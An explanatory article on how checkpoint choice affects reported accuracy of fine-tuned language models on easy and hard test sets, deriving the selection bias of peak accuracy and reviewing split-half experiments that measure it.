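# Peak accuracy on easy and hard held-out sets in the evaluation of fine-tuned models

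## Fine-tuning runs, easy and hard test sets, and peak accuracy

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already learned from a large body of general data. The developer trains this base model on a much smaller set of examples from one kind of task, such as mathematics problems with worked answers, adjusting its internal weights to improve it at that task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives rewards based on their quality. Both methods train the model in many small steps, and one complete fine-tuning is called a training run. Developers also measure training in epochs, or passes through the training data.

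During a fine-tuning run, training software periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained language models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters for between 249 and 756 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and one more at the end, which gave 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints per run. A run's accuracy curve plots the accuracy of its checkpoints against the step number. Across 75 runs, the median gap in accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points. When a paper reports a single accuracy for a run, the choice of checkpoint can therefore change the result by several points.

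Researchers usually divide their questions into three parts. The model learns from the training set. The validation set serves for decisions about the training, and the test set for measuring the result once those decisions are over. Validation and test questions are both held-out, meaning that they stay out of training. Liu and Wang (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameter Optimization for Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models*, put the scheme into a formula for choosing hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a developer fixes before training begins. In slightly simplified notation, the chosen setting is

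h* = the h in S that maximises f(h, training set, validation set),

where S is the range of settings under consideration and f is the validation score of a model trained with setting h. The test set does not appear in the formula. Picking a checkpoint is a decision of the same sort, so the same separation ought to apply to it. Liu and Wang's own results show what can happen to a score that guides a choice. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same, a random search over settings for the language model Electra reached a validation accuracy of 90.4%, against 89.2% for the recommended settings. On the test set the order was the other way round, 87.5% against 87.9%.

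### Easy and hard sets

Many papers further divide the held-out questions by difficulty. The easy set contains questions about as difficult as the training data, and the hard set contains more difficult ones. By comparing the two scores, researchers can look for easy-to-hard generalisation, which is improvement on hard questions after training only on easier ones. Their interest is partly practical, because answers to hard questions can be expensive to collect and more likely to contain errors. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that language models trained on easier data did relatively well on harder questions. It concluded that easy training data may be the better choice when people can collect more of it or label it more accurately.

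Which questions count as hard depends on whether people or models are answering them, and on the base model. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions from the answers of thousands of language models and found that, for most datasets, it had little to do with human measures such as school grade and question length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, observed that a stronger base model benefits from a broader range of training difficulties than a weaker one. Two papers that both report "hard accuracy" may therefore have measured different things.

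Readers may take the easy score as in-distribution performance, on questions from the same source as the training data, and the hard score as out-of-distribution performance, on questions from a different source. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) defines its measures this way. It averages accuracy separately over the in-distribution difficulty levels and the higher levels, and defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the two averages.

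This reading holds only if the training data are easy. If a developer trains on olympiad problems, the hard set is in-distribution and school arithmetic is out-of-distribution. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained five models, each on one of five difficulty levels, and gave them all the same test, with equal numbers of questions from every level. The easiest questions in that test are in-distribution for the model trained on the easiest level and out-of-distribution for the other four.

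The same score on the easy set can also have different causes. Liu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on synthetic arithmetic word problems and tested it on problems with 2 to 20 operations, using the number of operations as the measure of difficulty. After training on relatively easy problems, the model improved on easy questions and got worse on harder ones. After training on very hard problems, with too few of them to learn from, it got worse at every level, including the one it had trained on. Liu and colleagues attribute this general decline to poor learning within the training distribution, which made the model forget what it could do before. A lower easy-set score after training on hard problems is therefore weak evidence about how skill transfers between difficulty levels.

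Test questions can also differ from the training data in ways other than difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) presented the same problems as ordinary text, graphs or computer code. Each problem asked for the shortest time in which someone could finish a task with several steps, some of which could run in parallel. Models trained on graphs or code did well on the form they had practised but did not reliably improve on the text version. Dialect also affected accuracy. The best small model in the study scored 78.2% on the standard English test and 57.3% on a version in African American Vernacular English. A hard set does not measure the effects of such changes, but if its questions also differ from the training data in wording or format, those differences may partly explain a low score.

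### One run, three ways to score it

Suppose, for example, a developer fine-tunes a model on easy questions only and saves ten checkpoints. The easy set has 1,000 questions and the hard set has 100.

| Checkpoint | Easy set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 72 | 31 |
| 2 | 75 | 34 |
| 3 | 78 | 33 |
| 4 | 80 | 38 |
| 5 | 81 | 33 |
| 6 | 82 | 35 |
| 7 | 82 | 32 |
| 8 | 83 | 31 |
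| 9 | 82 | 33 |
| 10 | 82 | 32 |

Easy accuracy rises quickly and stays at 82 or 83% from checkpoint 6. Hard accuracy varies between 31 and 38% with no obvious trend. One question changes accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the easy set and by 1 point on the hard set, so the jump in hard-set accuracy from 33 to 38% at checkpoint 4 is a net change of five answers.

Let a(t) be the accuracy of checkpoint t on a given held-out set, and v(t) its accuracy on a separate validation set, where t runs from 1 to the last checkpoint T. Then:

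- Peak accuracy = the maximum of a(t) over all t.
- Final accuracy = a(T), at a training length fixed in advance.
- Validation-selected accuracy = a(t*), where t* is the checkpoint with the highest v(t).

On the easy set, peak accuracy is 83% and final accuracy is 82%, gains of 13 and 12 points over the base model, so it hardly matters which one a paper reports. On the hard set, peak accuracy is 38% and final accuracy is 32%, gains of 8 and 2 points. Validation-selected accuracy depends on which validation questions the developer has. A developer without hard validation questions might use the easy set instead. Easy accuracy is highest at checkpoint 8, where hard accuracy is 31%, a gain of 1 point. A paper could therefore use the same ten checkpoints to report that easy training helped a good deal on hard questions or that it barely helped.

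The choice also affects the generalisation gap. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is 40 points for the base model and 50 for the final checkpoint, although the final checkpoint is more accurate on both sets. Subtracting peak hard accuracy from peak easy accuracy gives 45 points, but the two peaks belong to different checkpoints. The gap is 52 points at checkpoint 8, where easy accuracy peaks, and 42 at checkpoint 4, where hard accuracy peaks.

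Peak accuracy is a maximum, so it can never be lower than final or validation-selected accuracy on the same questions. The gaps between the three vary widely. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, report all three for models that classify medical images after training on partly wrong labels, though they use an average over the last few epochs in place of the final score. In one test with nine types of tissue and a label noise rate of 50%, ordinary training reached a peak of 93.8%. The validation-selected accuracy was 93.0%, even though the validation labels also contained errors, and the average over the last epochs was 52.3%. At a noise rate of 90%, the peak was still the highest of the three at 13.4%, compared with 9.7% for validation-selected accuracy and 10.2% for the average over the last epochs. Random guessing among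 nine types would get about 11%, so the models had probably learned almost nothing at that noise rate.

### Why researchers use the peak

One reason to compare fine-tuning methods by peak accuracy is that they need different amounts of training. In *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026) compared seven ways of fine-tuning an image model on 19 tasks. Their own method reached its best checkpoint after 24 epochs on average, and the other six needed between 35 and 72. Stopping every run at the same epoch would therefore favour some methods over others. An early stop favours the faster methods: the new method led its best rival by 4.0 points after 10 epochs, but by only 1.0 after 35. A late stop can put a fast method at a disadvantage, because its model may have started to overfit by the time a slower method peaks.

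The usual protocol for this benchmark scores each task at its own best checkpoint. Under that protocol, Kialy and Ben-Artzi's new method scored 73.6% and its strongest rival 73.7%. When they instead scored all tasks at a single epoch, 35 for their method and 100 for the rival, the scores fell to 73.1% and 72.7%, which put their method ahead. These shifts are small, but the top three methods were within 0.4 points of one another under the usual protocol.

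A defender of final accuracy could argue that each method should get a separate run for each training length, with settings tuned to that length. Kialy and Ben-Artzi did this for six of the tasks, trying five learning rates for each rival method at each length. This comparison is cleaner but takes many times as much computing, which largely explains why researchers settle for the best point on a single curve.

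A developer who sees accuracy falling can stop the run or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Liu and Wang say the best checkpoint is more widely used than the last in ordinary fine-tuning. When they compared the two on three language tasks, the best checkpoint had higher accuracy on both validation and test questions. They picked it by validation accuracy, so their result supports keeping an earlier checkpoint, but not the habit of taking the maximum accuracy across checkpoints on the test set.

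Late collapse, a steep fall in accuracy towards the end of a run, strengthens the case for reporting peak accuracy because it can hide what a model had learned. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, trained a small code-writing model that performed best after 4 of 10 epochs and solved nothing by the seventh. Other models in their study peaked and collapsed at different epochs, so a common stopping point would have come before the fall for some and after it for others. Final accuracy can also suggest differences in learning where there were hardly any. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports three variants of a reasoning method that all peaked between 72.7 and 73.1% accuracy but ended at 0, 3 and 15% because they differed in how much they kept of what they had learned. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHyVE*, publish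 peak and late-training scores together for this reason. In their simulated robot-arm task, the best training schedule had an average peak success rate of 0.389 and a final one of 0.163, so either figure alone would give a lopsided picture of the method.

Finally, researchers sometimes want an upper estimate. The best checkpoint is the natural place to look when they are testing whether training on easy problems can improve a model on hard ones at all. Ma and colleagues describe the best test accuracy as reflecting the upper bound of what a model can do. This slightly overstates it, since another learning rate or a checkpoint saved between two others might have done better still. But a measure with an upward bias is useful for negative results. If the hard accuracy in the invented run had never risen above 30%, even the best checkpoint would have shown no gain, which would have been stronger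 evidence against easy-to-hard generalisation than any final score.

The upward bias in peak accuracy is a problem for positive results. The peak is partly luck, since, as Chang and colleagues point out, the checkpoint that looks best on a limited set of questions may owe some of its lead to the sample. The amount by which this raises its score above its true accuracy is called selection bias. Finding the peak may also require labels that nobody would have, which is called oracle selection. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) treats easy-to-hard methods as a way to train models on tasks beyond human capabilities, where there would be no correct answers to check a checkpoint against.

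## Theory: why the highest of several scores is too high

Selection bias can arise even when every score is right on average, because the checkpoint with the highest score is more likely than the others to have scored too high by chance. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. People who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect some disappointment, even if none of the estimates is biased. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) applies the point to machine learning, where researchers choose between models using scores from a limited sample of data. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) lists picking the best of many checkpoints on one validation set as an example of the same effect.

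Let μ(t) be the true accuracy of checkpoint t, meaning its accuracy over all questions of the kind in the held-out set, and let a(t) be its measured accuracy, as before. If each a(t) is right on average, then

average of the highest a(t) ≥ highest μ(t).

To see why, take the checkpoint that is truly best. On average, its measured score equals the highest μ(t), and the peak is never lower than that score. When another checkpoint happens to score higher, the peak exceeds the best checkpoint's score, which raises the peak's average above the highest μ(t). *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same inequality for randomised experiments in which a company tests several versions of something and adopts the winner. The inequality gives only the direction of the bias, whose size depends on how large the errors are, how many checkpoints are compared and how similar they are.

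### The standard error of an accuracy

An accuracy is an average of ones and zeros, one for each right answer and zero for each wrong one. If the true accuracy is p, a single answer differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. The average squared difference, or variance, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging over n independently drawn questions divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the score, is the square root of the result:

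σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

In the invented run, the ten checkpoints average about 33% on the 100 hard questions and about 80% on the 1,000 easy ones. A single checkpoint's score has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points on the hard set and 1.3 on the easy set. Most of the difference comes from the number of questions, and a little comes from the accuracy p, because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%.

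*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives a model with 50% accuracy a 95% margin of ±16.3 points on 36 questions and ±4.4 points on 500. Both figures match the formula, since a 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors. The guide says a 36-question test can serve as a rough check on a run but should never be used to choose a checkpoint.

The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger set. A developer who cares only about these 100 questions, and whose model always answers them the same way, has no sampling error. But papers nearly always use hard accuracy to estimate performance on hard questions in general.

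### The expected maximum of equally good checkpoints

In the simplest case, k checkpoints have the same true accuracy μ, so their scores differ only by chance. The errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The peak score is then μ plus σ times the largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

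Let Φ(x) be the probability that one such number is below x, and φ(x) the height of the bell curve at x. All k numbers are below x with probability Φ(x)^k. The derivative of this, kΦ(x)^(k−1)φ(x), is the probability density of the largest number, so its average is

m(k) = ∫ x · k · Φ(x)^(k−1) · φ(x) dx.

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general integral, which covers the second largest, the third largest and so on. A computer has to evaluate it for most values of k. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* includes a table of the results, in which m(k) is 1.54 for 10 numbers, 1.87 for 20 and 2.16 for 40. Going from 10 checkpoints to 40 therefore raises the multiplier by only 40%.

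The expected lift is the average amount by which the peak exceeds the common true accuracy, and it equals σ·m(k). For ten checkpoints it is 1.54 × 4.7 = 7.2 points on the hard set and 1.9 points on the easy set. If these assumptions held for the invented run, fine-tuning that had no effect on hard questions would still produce an average peak of 37% from a model whose true accuracy was 30%.

Some texts use √(2 ln k) in place of m(k). This is an upper bound, as a short argument shows. For any positive number s, the exponential of s times the average maximum is at most the average of exp(s × maximum), because the exponential function curves upwards. That in turn is at most the sum of the averages of exp(sZ) over all k numbers, which for standard normal numbers equals k·exp(s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

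m(k) ≤ (ln k)/s + s/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k). Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, points out that the bound does not require independent numbers. It is a poor estimate for runs of ordinary length, though. For ten checkpoints it is 2.15, which would put the expected lift on the hard set at 10.1 points instead of 7.2. Even for 40 checkpoints it is 26% too high.

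### Why answering the same questions reduces the bias

Independent errors are a bad assumption for checkpoints of one run, because all of them answer the same questions and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. If the 100 hard questions happen to be harder than usual, every score will be too low. Arbuzov observes more generally that an error that shifts every candidate's score by the same amount cannot change which one scores highest.

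To work out the effect, split each checkpoint's error into a part common to the whole run and a part of its own:

error of checkpoint t = σ(√ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · U(t)),

where C and all the U(t) are independent standard normal numbers. Each error still has standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The common part is the same for every checkpoint, so it drops out of the comparison between them, and it averages zero. What remains is the largest of k independent numbers with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). Hence

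expected lift = σ · √(1 − ρ) · m(k).

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to calculate the average highest value when every pair of values has the same correlation, starting from the average for uncorrelated values. Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju (2009), in *The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values*, also use results for independent values to derive those for dependent ones.

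If ρ is 0.8 in the invented run, the bias is √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.45 times what it would be with independent errors.

| Checkpoints | Hard set, independent | Hard set, ρ = 0.8 | Easy set, independent | Easy set, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 10.2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

*Expected lift of the peak above the true accuracy, in percentage points, for equally good checkpoints.*

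If two checkpoints have the same accuracy p, and their correctness on a question has correlation ρ, then exactly one of them is right with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). For p = 0.33 and ρ = 0.8, they would differ on about 9 of the 100 hard questions, compared with 44 if their errors were independent.

Real correlations probably differ from pair to pair, since checkpoints saved close together should be more alike than those saved far apart. For normal errors of equal size, the expected lift lies between the values for the lowest and highest correlations in the run. If the correlations in the example ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, the lift on the hard set would be between 2.3 and 4.0 points.

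Developers should score all checkpoints on the same questions, as they usually do. Giving each checkpoint its own questions would make the errors independent, but if 100 questions were split among ten checkpoints, each would answer only ten, and the standard error would rise to about 15 points. The normal formula then gives an expected lift above 20 points. The formula overestimates the lift for such small tests, but the lift would still be clearly above 3.2 points.

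### Bounds that hold without the normal distribution

A score on 100 questions moves in steps of one point and cannot go below 0 or above 100%, so its errors are only approximately normal. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved limits on the bias for errors of any shape, and checked the proofs by computer. Let V be the sum of the variances of the k scores. When all scores are equally noisy, √V = σ√k. The average of the largest error is at most

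- √((k − 1)/(2k)) · √V if the errors are independent,
- ((k − 1)/k) · √V if no two errors are negatively correlated.

Each limit is sharp, meaning that some pattern of errors reaches it exactly. For the ten hard scores, the limits are 10.0 and 13.4 points. The normal formula gave 7.2 points for independent errors, so an unfavourable error distribution could add almost 3 points.

The limit for nonnegative correlation is the higher one, although correlation reduced the bias in the normal model. This is because it has to cover errors with zero correlation that still depend on one another in some other way, and the worst case is of that sort. It also takes no account of how strong the correlation is. A more general inequality in the same paper does:

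average of the largest error ≤ √((k − 1)/k) · √(V − k · E[ē²]),

where ē is the mean of the k errors and E[ē²] is the average of its square. If every pair has correlation ρ, the right-hand side simplifies to σ√(1 − ρ) · (k − 1)/√k. The factor √(1 − ρ) therefore does not depend on the bell curve. Only the multiplier changes, from 1.54 to 2.85 for ten checkpoints, and the limit for the hard set at ρ = 0.8 is 6.0 points, compared with an expected lift of 3.2 under normal errors.

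These limits are less useful for long runs, because they grow roughly with √k, while the normal multiplier never exceeds √(2 ln k). With 40 checkpoints, the limit for nonnegatively correlated errors is 29 points on the hard set. The normal formula usually gives a better estimate. Viakhirev and colleagues compared it with bias computed from real question-by-question results. The true bias was typically 60% of the normal prediction with 16 questions and 96% with 1,024. Their candidates were prompt settings for one language model and small classifiers, not checkpoints, but the approximation should improve similarly for checkpoints as the number of questions grows.

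### Luck and real advantage

So far all checkpoints have been equally good. In a real run some are probably better than others, and the peak may beat the final score partly for that reason. Let c be the checkpoint with the highest score and T the last one. Then

a(c) − a(T) = [μ(c) − μ(T)] + [a(c) − μ(c)] − [a(T) − μ(T)].

The first bracket is the real advantage of the chosen checkpoint over the last. The second is the error in the chosen checkpoint's score, and its average is the selection bias. The third is the error in the last checkpoint's score, which averages zero because the developer fixed the training length before seeing any results. On average, peak accuracy therefore exceeds final accuracy by the real advantage plus the selection bias. The real advantage can be negative, since a checkpoint chosen for a luckily high score may be worse than the last one.

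In the invented run, the distance on the hard set is 6 points, from 32% to 38%. With ten equally good checkpoints and ρ = 0.8, luck alone would produce a distance of 3.2 points on average and 6 or more in about one run in eight, so the 6 points are weak evidence that checkpoint 4 is really better.

"Too high" can also mean two things, depending on the comparison. Berman and colleagues separate the winner's excess over its own true value from its excess over the true value of the best option. Suppose that checkpoint 4, with its score of 38%, has a true accuracy of 34%, and that the best checkpoint in the run is really number 6, at 35%. The score is 4 points too high for checkpoint 4 and 3 points too high as an estimate of the best the run achieved. The remaining point is the regret, the accuracy that the developer loses by keeping the wrong checkpoint. In general,

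excess over the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy − excess over the best true accuracy = regret.

The selection bias of a peak score is the average amount by which it exceeds the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy. Testing that checkpoint on fresh questions removes this bias but not the regret, which is the accuracy lost by choosing a checkpoint other than the best one.

Selection bias shrinks when one checkpoint is clearly best. With two checkpoints there is an exact formula. If their true accuracies differ by δ, and the difference between their errors has standard deviation θ = σ√(2(1 − ρ)), then

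selection bias = θ · φ(δ/θ).

On the hard set with ρ = 0.8, θ is 3.0 points. The bias is 1.2 points if the two checkpoints are equally good, 0.7 if one is 3 points better and 0.2 if it is 6 points better. The bias shrinks as the gap widens because the better checkpoint then wins whether its error is positive or negative, and errors of both signs mostly cancel out. When the gap is narrow, a checkpoint with a negative error tends to lose, so the error in the winning score tends to be positive.

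In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart and whose errors are independent with standard deviation 1.

| Distance between options | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

A simulation error made the original figures too small (0.22 for a distance of 1 and 0.05 for a distance of 2). The bias therefore persists at larger distances than it appeared from the 2006 paper. One unit in this table is σ√(1 − ρ), or 2.1 points on the hard set. The bias nearly vanishes only when three checkpoints are about 6 points apart, and few runs have gaps that large between their best checkpoints.

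Weak early checkpoints reduce the bias for a similar reason. On the easy set, the first three scored 72, 75 and 78%, so they had almost no chance of scoring highest. If only the last five had a realistic chance, the multiplier would be 1.16 instead of 1.54, and the expected lift would be 0.7 points instead of 0.9.

### When the bias cancels between two methods

The expected difference between the peak accuracies of methods A and B is the true difference between the chosen checkpoints plus the difference between the two selection biases. Researchers often defend peak accuracy by arguing that it inflates every method's score equally, which would make the second part zero. This holds if both methods have the same number of checkpoints, the same noise and correlation, and the same pattern of true accuracies along the run. Researchers should also test both methods on the same questions. Otherwise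 one method may get an easier sample, and accuracies measured on sets of different sizes have different standard errors.

Even then, the biases cancel only on average. The highest of ten errors varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the hard set at ρ = 0.8. If these highest errors are independent between the two methods, the difference between the methods' peaks has a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points.

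The defence fails completely when the comparison is with a base model, which researchers usually score only once. A single score has no selection bias, so the reported gain includes the fine-tuned model's entire bias. The invented run shows a peak gain of 8 points on the hard set. Ten checkpoints exactly as good as the base model would still show a peak gain of about 3 points on average.

A method with a more volatile accuracy curve also has an advantage. Suppose method B changes the model more between checkpoints, perhaps because of a higher learning rate, and its errors have a correlation of 0.6 instead of 0.8. Its expected lift on the hard set is 4.6 points, 1.3 more than method A's, although the two methods are equally good. Cawley and Talbot found that biased test procedures for comparing learning algorithms were unfair in the same way, favouring the combinations of algorithm and model-selection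 method most prone to over-fitting the selection score. They also found that the effects of such over-fitting were often as large as the differences between algorithms. Researchers therefore cannot correct a biased comparison by acknowledging that all its scores are somewhat high.

They explain that a selection score can mislead through its variance as well as its bias. Researchers may choose a worse model using a score that is right on average but very noisy than using a slightly biased score with little noise. For choosing a checkpoint, a larger validation set matters more than removing a constant error that affects all checkpoints equally.

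More frequent evaluation also raises the peak. If two equally good methods have 40 and 10 checkpoints, and the correlation between checkpoints is the same in both runs, the expected difference between their peaks is (2.16 − 1.54) × 2.1 = 1.3 points on the hard set. If the extra checkpoints come from shorter intervals within the same run, they will resemble their neighbours more closely and raise the peak less. For the longest runs of Chang and colleagues, with 31 checkpoints, the multiplier is 2.06, about a third higher than for 10. Trying several learning rates also raises the peak, because a researcher who tries four and keeps the highest score from any of them has four times as many chances of getting a high score by luck.

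The bias also differs between the easy and hard sets of a single run. In the example, the expected lift is 0.9 points on the easy set and 3.2 on the hard set, so peak scores make the gap between easy and hard accuracy look about 2.4 points smaller than it is. In the invented run, the peaks are 45 points apart and the final scores are 50 points apart, so luck could explain about half of the apparent 5-point narrowing. A paper that uses peak accuracy on a small hard set will tend to overstate easy-to-hard generalisation even if it treats all its methods alike.

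### Noise from sampled answers and from seeds

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same checkpoint can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Let q be its probability of answering a particular question correctly. The variance of a single answer then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of q between questions + average of q(1 − q).

The second part is sampling noise. With one answer per question, the standard error of a score is the same as before, because the two parts still add up to p(1 − p). But the errors of different checkpoints are less correlated, because question difficulty is common to all checkpoints while the sampling noise is new each time. The expected lift is therefore larger.

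If sampling accounted for half the variance on the hard set, even ten tests of the same checkpoint would have errors with a correlation of only 0.5, and the best of the ten scores would be 5.1 points too high on average. Averaging four sampled answers per question would reduce this error to 2.6 points. Viakhirev and colleagues averaged two answers per question for their randomly sampled settings, which halves the sampling part of the variance.

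The checkpoints also depend on the seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. A seed that makes a whole run slightly better or worse does not change which of its checkpoints scores highest, but it makes a comparison between two methods less certain. A developer who reports the best of several seeds takes a maximum over runs as well as over checkpoints. With five seeds whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will on average be 2.3 points above what the method usually achieves. That particular model may really be better, so retesting it on fresh questions would not expose the problem, which would show up only in new training runs.

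The same distinction applies within a run. Checkpoint 4 might truly be the best model in the invented run because of chance events in training that another seed would not repeat. The developer would gain from keeping it, but its advantage would not be due to the method.

Averaging over seeds helps only if it is done before choosing a checkpoint. Five runs like the invented one would each peak about 3.2 points too high on the hard set, so the average of their peaks would be too high by the same amount. If the researchers instead averaged the five scores at each step and then took the maximum of the averaged curve, the expected excess would fall to about 1.4 points, provided that the checkpoints' own errors were independent between runs.

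### The unknown correlation and the unknown spread

None of these formulas can supply the real correlation between the checkpoints' errors or the real spread of their true accuracies, and both differ from run to run. Nor can a reader work them out from a published accuracy curve. If s is the standard deviation of the true accuracies, the variance of the scores along the curve is roughly

s² + σ²(1 − ρ),

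so a small real spread with a low correlation looks the same as a larger real spread with a high one.

The ten hard scores in the invented run have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If ρ is 0.8, luck alone would produce exactly that much, so none of the variance would come from real differences between checkpoints. If ρ is 0.9, luck would produce 1.5 points, and about half of the variance must come from real differences. In Arbuzov's formula, the selection bias is √(1 − λ) times what it would be for equally good candidates with the same errors, where λ is the share of the variance between scores that reflects real differences. In either case the peak should be about 3.2 points above the run's average. All of that is luck at ρ = 0.8, and about 1.6 points of it are luck at ρ = 0.9.

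Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls a high estimate back towards the value expected beforehand. In this simple model, the best estimate of the winning checkpoint's accuracy is the run's average plus λ times the checkpoint's lead over that average. On the hard set, the average is 33.2% and checkpoint 4 leads it by 4.8 points. This gives a corrected accuracy of 33% if ρ is 0.8 and 36% if ρ is 0.9.

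Developers who record every answer can estimate ρ by counting the questions on which two checkpoints differ. Two equally accurate checkpoints should differ on about 9 of the hard set's 100 questions if ρ is 0.8 and on between 4 and 5 if it is 0.9, a gap that chance could easily obscure. A standard deviation calculated from ten scores is also accurate only to within about a quarter, so even complete records from one short run would give a rough estimate.

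## Experiments that choose a model on some questions and score it on others

Researchers can estimate selection bias without knowing how strongly the checkpoints' errors are correlated. They choose a checkpoint by its score on one set of questions, then test it on a second set of the same kind. The second score is right on average because those questions did not influence the choice. The average drop from the first score to the second therefore measures the bias.

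Chang and colleagues applied this idea to 75 fine-tuning runs with 1,038 checkpoints in total. The runs came from 24 configurations (combinations of model, task and training settings), most of which they repeated with three seeds. In 45 runs the model trained on school mathematics problems, in 15 on harder competition problems and in 15 on commonsense questions. The three test sets had 1,319, 500 and 4,000 questions. On these full test sets, peak accuracy was 0.97 percentage points higher than final accuracy on average, a gap that mixes luck with any real advantage of the best checkpoint.

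### The split-half test

To separate the two, they followed the same procedure for every run:

1. Divide the test questions at random into two halves.
2. Find the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half.
3. Measure its lead over the final checkpoint on that half.
4. Measure the lead of the same checkpoint on the other half.
5. Swap the halves and repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. Do all this for 200 random divisions and average the results.

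In one division of the invented run's 100 hard questions, checkpoint 4 might get 22 of the first 50 right and 16 of the other 50, while the final checkpoint gets 16 right in each half. A developer who chose checkpoint 4 on the first half would see it lead by 12 points there and by none on the other half. The developer could still conclude very little from a single run of this size. Dividing the questions 200 times evens out the luck of the division, but there are still only 100 questions, and with ρ = 0.8 the difference between two checkpoints on all of them has a standard error of 3 points.

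Across the 75 runs, the chosen checkpoint led the final one by 1.33 points on the half used for the choice and by 0.05 points on the other half (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.34). The difference between these leads is the selection bias, 1.29 points (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.59; the figures are rounded). Chang and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the 24 configurations with replacement 20,000 times, keeping each configuration's seeds together, and recomputing the average each time.

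The lead of 1.33 points is larger than the 0.97 on the full test sets because scores on half as many questions are noisier. If the checkpoints are about equally good, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the 1.29-point bias on half the questions should fall to about 1.29/√2 = 0.91 points on the full sets. Adding the 0.05 points that remained on unseen questions gives 0.96, close to the observed 0.97. Nearly all of the best checkpoint's average advantage in these runs was probably luck.

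The result also gives a rough value for the correlation ρ. At an accuracy of about 70%, the average standard error on the halves would be 1.9 points. The normal formula then gives a bias of 1.29 points if ρ is about 0.8, assuming that all checkpoints of a run are equally good. If only five per run had a realistic chance of scoring highest, ρ would be nearer 0.65. The value of 0.8 in the invented run is therefore plausible for fine-tuning of this kind, though ρ can vary.

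Choosing a checkpoint without using the correct answers can still bias its score. Chang and colleagues also tried checkpoint agreement, which picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all checkpoints of the run. The checkpoint it picked scored 0.28 points higher than the final checkpoint on the half of the questions used for the choice and 0.03 points lower on the other half. This bias was clearly above zero, though only about a quarter as large as the bias from choosing by accuracy.

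### Validation accuracy, validation loss and the final checkpoint

Developers who follow the usual rules choose a checkpoint on a separate validation set, so their test score has no selection bias, but choosing may still not improve accuracy. Chang and colleagues compared validation-selected accuracy with final accuracy in 81 runs (the original 75 plus six from two further configurations), using validation sets of a little over 300 examples. The average difference was −0.01 points, with an interval from −0.27 to +0.24. Selecting by checkpoint agreement on the validation questions did slightly better, at +0.14 points, but its interval also included zero (−0.05 to +0.32).

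In the original 75 runs, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than using the final checkpoint (interval −1.32 to −0.22). Validation loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word of the reference answer. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that a model can solve a problem correctly in words that differ from the reference solution, but the cause was not investigated. Two technical explanations were ruled out. Scoring complete answers instead of the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) led to the same choice in all 60 mathematics runs. Keeping only every fourth checkpoint still left an accuracy gap of 0.57 points.

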